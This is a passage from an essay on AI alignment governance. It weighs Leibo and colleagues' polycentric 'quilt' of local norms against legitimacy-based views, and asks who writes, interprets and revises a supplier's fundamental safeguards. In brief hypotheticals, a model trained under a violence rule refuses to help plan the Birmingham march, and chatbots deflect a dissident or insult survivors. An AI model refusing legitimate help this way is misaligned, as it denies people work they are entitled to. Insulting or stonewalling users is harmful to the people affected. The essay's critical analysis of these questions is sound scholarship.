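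In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues come closer still. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. They expect many AI systems to serve different ends, under standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm. They call this alignment, and it describes the comedy app and the customer-support app quite well.

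So the framework differs greatly from Yudkowsky's 2004 view but much less from Gabriel's or Zhi-Xuan's. Leibo and colleagues can fairly reply that some differences remain, including their interest in implicit norms. People can follow and enforce these norms, such as how close to stand to someone, but can hardly put them into words. A fair process that produces written principles will miss most of them, but a system that learns from people's approval and disapproval might pick them up.

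The other main difference counts against Leibo and colleagues. Gabriel and Keeling ask whether an arrangement can be justified to the people it affects, so a custom that lasts through fear fails their test even when society is calm. Leibo and colleagues count coercion and inertia, as well as legitimacy, among the things that hold societies together. This describes societies accurately, but as a design standard it gives no reason to prefer legitimacy to fear. Adding equal respect to their core, as Larmore's principle requires, would give them that reason, but they would then agree with Gabriel and Keeling about nearly everything except how much to leave to local norms.

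A difference of degree can still be important. Two countries with the same bill of rights can be very different to live in if one leaves nearly all decisions to its towns and the other makes nearly all of them in the capital. But a disagreement about how much to decide centrally is no longer about whether AI should follow values at all.

Fair processes are also hard to find. Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They argue that when people reasonably disagree about a moral question, none of the three gives a model's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. A written core would face the same problem as constitutional AI's list of principles.

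### Who controls the safeguards?

The framework already allows for a core, the "fundamental safety guardrails" that the supplier of the underlying model would maintain while others customize the rest. The quilt paper doesn't list these guardrails or explain what makes one fundamental.

As described, the supplier writes them. This fits poorly with polycentric governance, which is supposed to spread authority over many bodies. Leibo and colleagues think the fundamental risk from powerful AI is that one entity or a tight coalition might concentrate overwhelming power, and they want to ensure that "no single patch" of the quilt comes to dominate. A company whose rules apply in thousands of apps holds a kind of authority that the communities using those apps don't share, although refusing to help people make bombs doesn't by itself give it overwhelming power.

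*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that, with few exceptions, current alignment methods don't allow meaningful public participation and aren't publicly accountable. The public can't inspect many of the leading reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The paper proposes drawing on law, because legal rules come from legitimate institutions and processes. In many places, that would give the safeguards a more legitimate source. But in Louisville in 1915, it would have meant enforcing the segregation ordinance, so the core would need a principle for rejecting bad laws.

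People also have to interpret the safeguards after they are published. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that in a substantial part of the data used to train models on people's preferences, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Someone then has to use their own judgment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion" and compares the annotators who exercise it to judges. Annotators who give different priority to a principle such as "Reduce patient anxiety" will prefer different answers to the same patient. The paper warns of "alignment-washing", where an official-looking set of principles creates a false impression that a system is ethical.

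Suppose a supplier publishes the safeguard "Don't help people cause violence", and annotators review a helpful answer to a request to plan the Birmingham march. One marks it as a violation because a riot may follow, while another marks it as acceptable because the marchers won't attack anyone. Both have applied the published text. Whether the model helps then depends on which reading prevailed in training, and people who read the safeguard on the supplier's website can't tell which one did. Testing the model on a fixed set of examples may not reveal it either. Razeghi shows that such tests can miss failures when the model's own answers in use differ from the examples.

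Implicit norms are also slow to revise, which the 2026 paper by Leibo and colleagues helps to explain. Explicit norms, such as laws, often come with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which are rules for changing other rules. A legislature can repeal a law in an afternoon, but implicit norms change through repetition instead of argument. Leibo and colleagues compare implicit norms to behaviour that developers train into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Such training is more robust than an instruction in the prompt.

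By this comparison, a published safeguard is explicit for the people who read it but more like an implicit norm in the model. A community could win the argument about a safeguard and still have to wait for the supplier to retrain the model, unless it had the weights and could retrain it itself. It could then also remove the safeguards it disliked, which would no longer be fundamental. Revising the core openly would require a secondary rule on who may propose a change, who decides, and when the company must act on the decision.

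Training may also spread the supplier's values beyond the safeguards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after standard alignment training. Afterwards, the models' answers were less varied, and their distribution was less similar to that of human answers. The finding is about alignment training in general, so it doesn't show that a few narrow safeguards would have this effect. But it is a reason to check whether training a model on a thin core of values affects its answers more broadly than intended.

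It also matters who can contest a safeguard. Community customization gives no say to outsiders, such as the survivors whom the extremist forum's chatbot insults. Gabriel and Keeling's standard gives the survivors a say because the system affects them. Rorty's version of the local concession might exclude the forum's members if they share too few of our beliefs for a fruitful conversation.

A supplier might try to represent all these people by having a model simulate their objections. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Levine and colleagues for AI systems to anticipate the counterarguments of affected parties. It contrasts this with Habermas's view that justification requires actual discourse with those people, and notes that simulations by current language models still fall short on ethically contested questions. Simulated objections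 could help a company notice a problem early, but if the company writes the safeguards, simulates the complaints and judges the replies, the affected people have taken no part in the discussion.

Stating the core would still help the dissident. Someone whose chatbot changes the subject can't tell whether it is following a local norm, obeying a law, or applying its supplier's view that calm matters more than discussion. A published core would make that clearer, and the dissident could then dispute the ranking directly. It would also supply the premise missing from Leibo and colleagues' argument. But publishing step 5 wouldn't show that it is true, or confirm step 4, which they haven't tested. Nor would it give the dissident any power over the chatbot. That would require a binding rule on how the company changes the safeguards, and the dissident's own government would probably demand a say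 in it.
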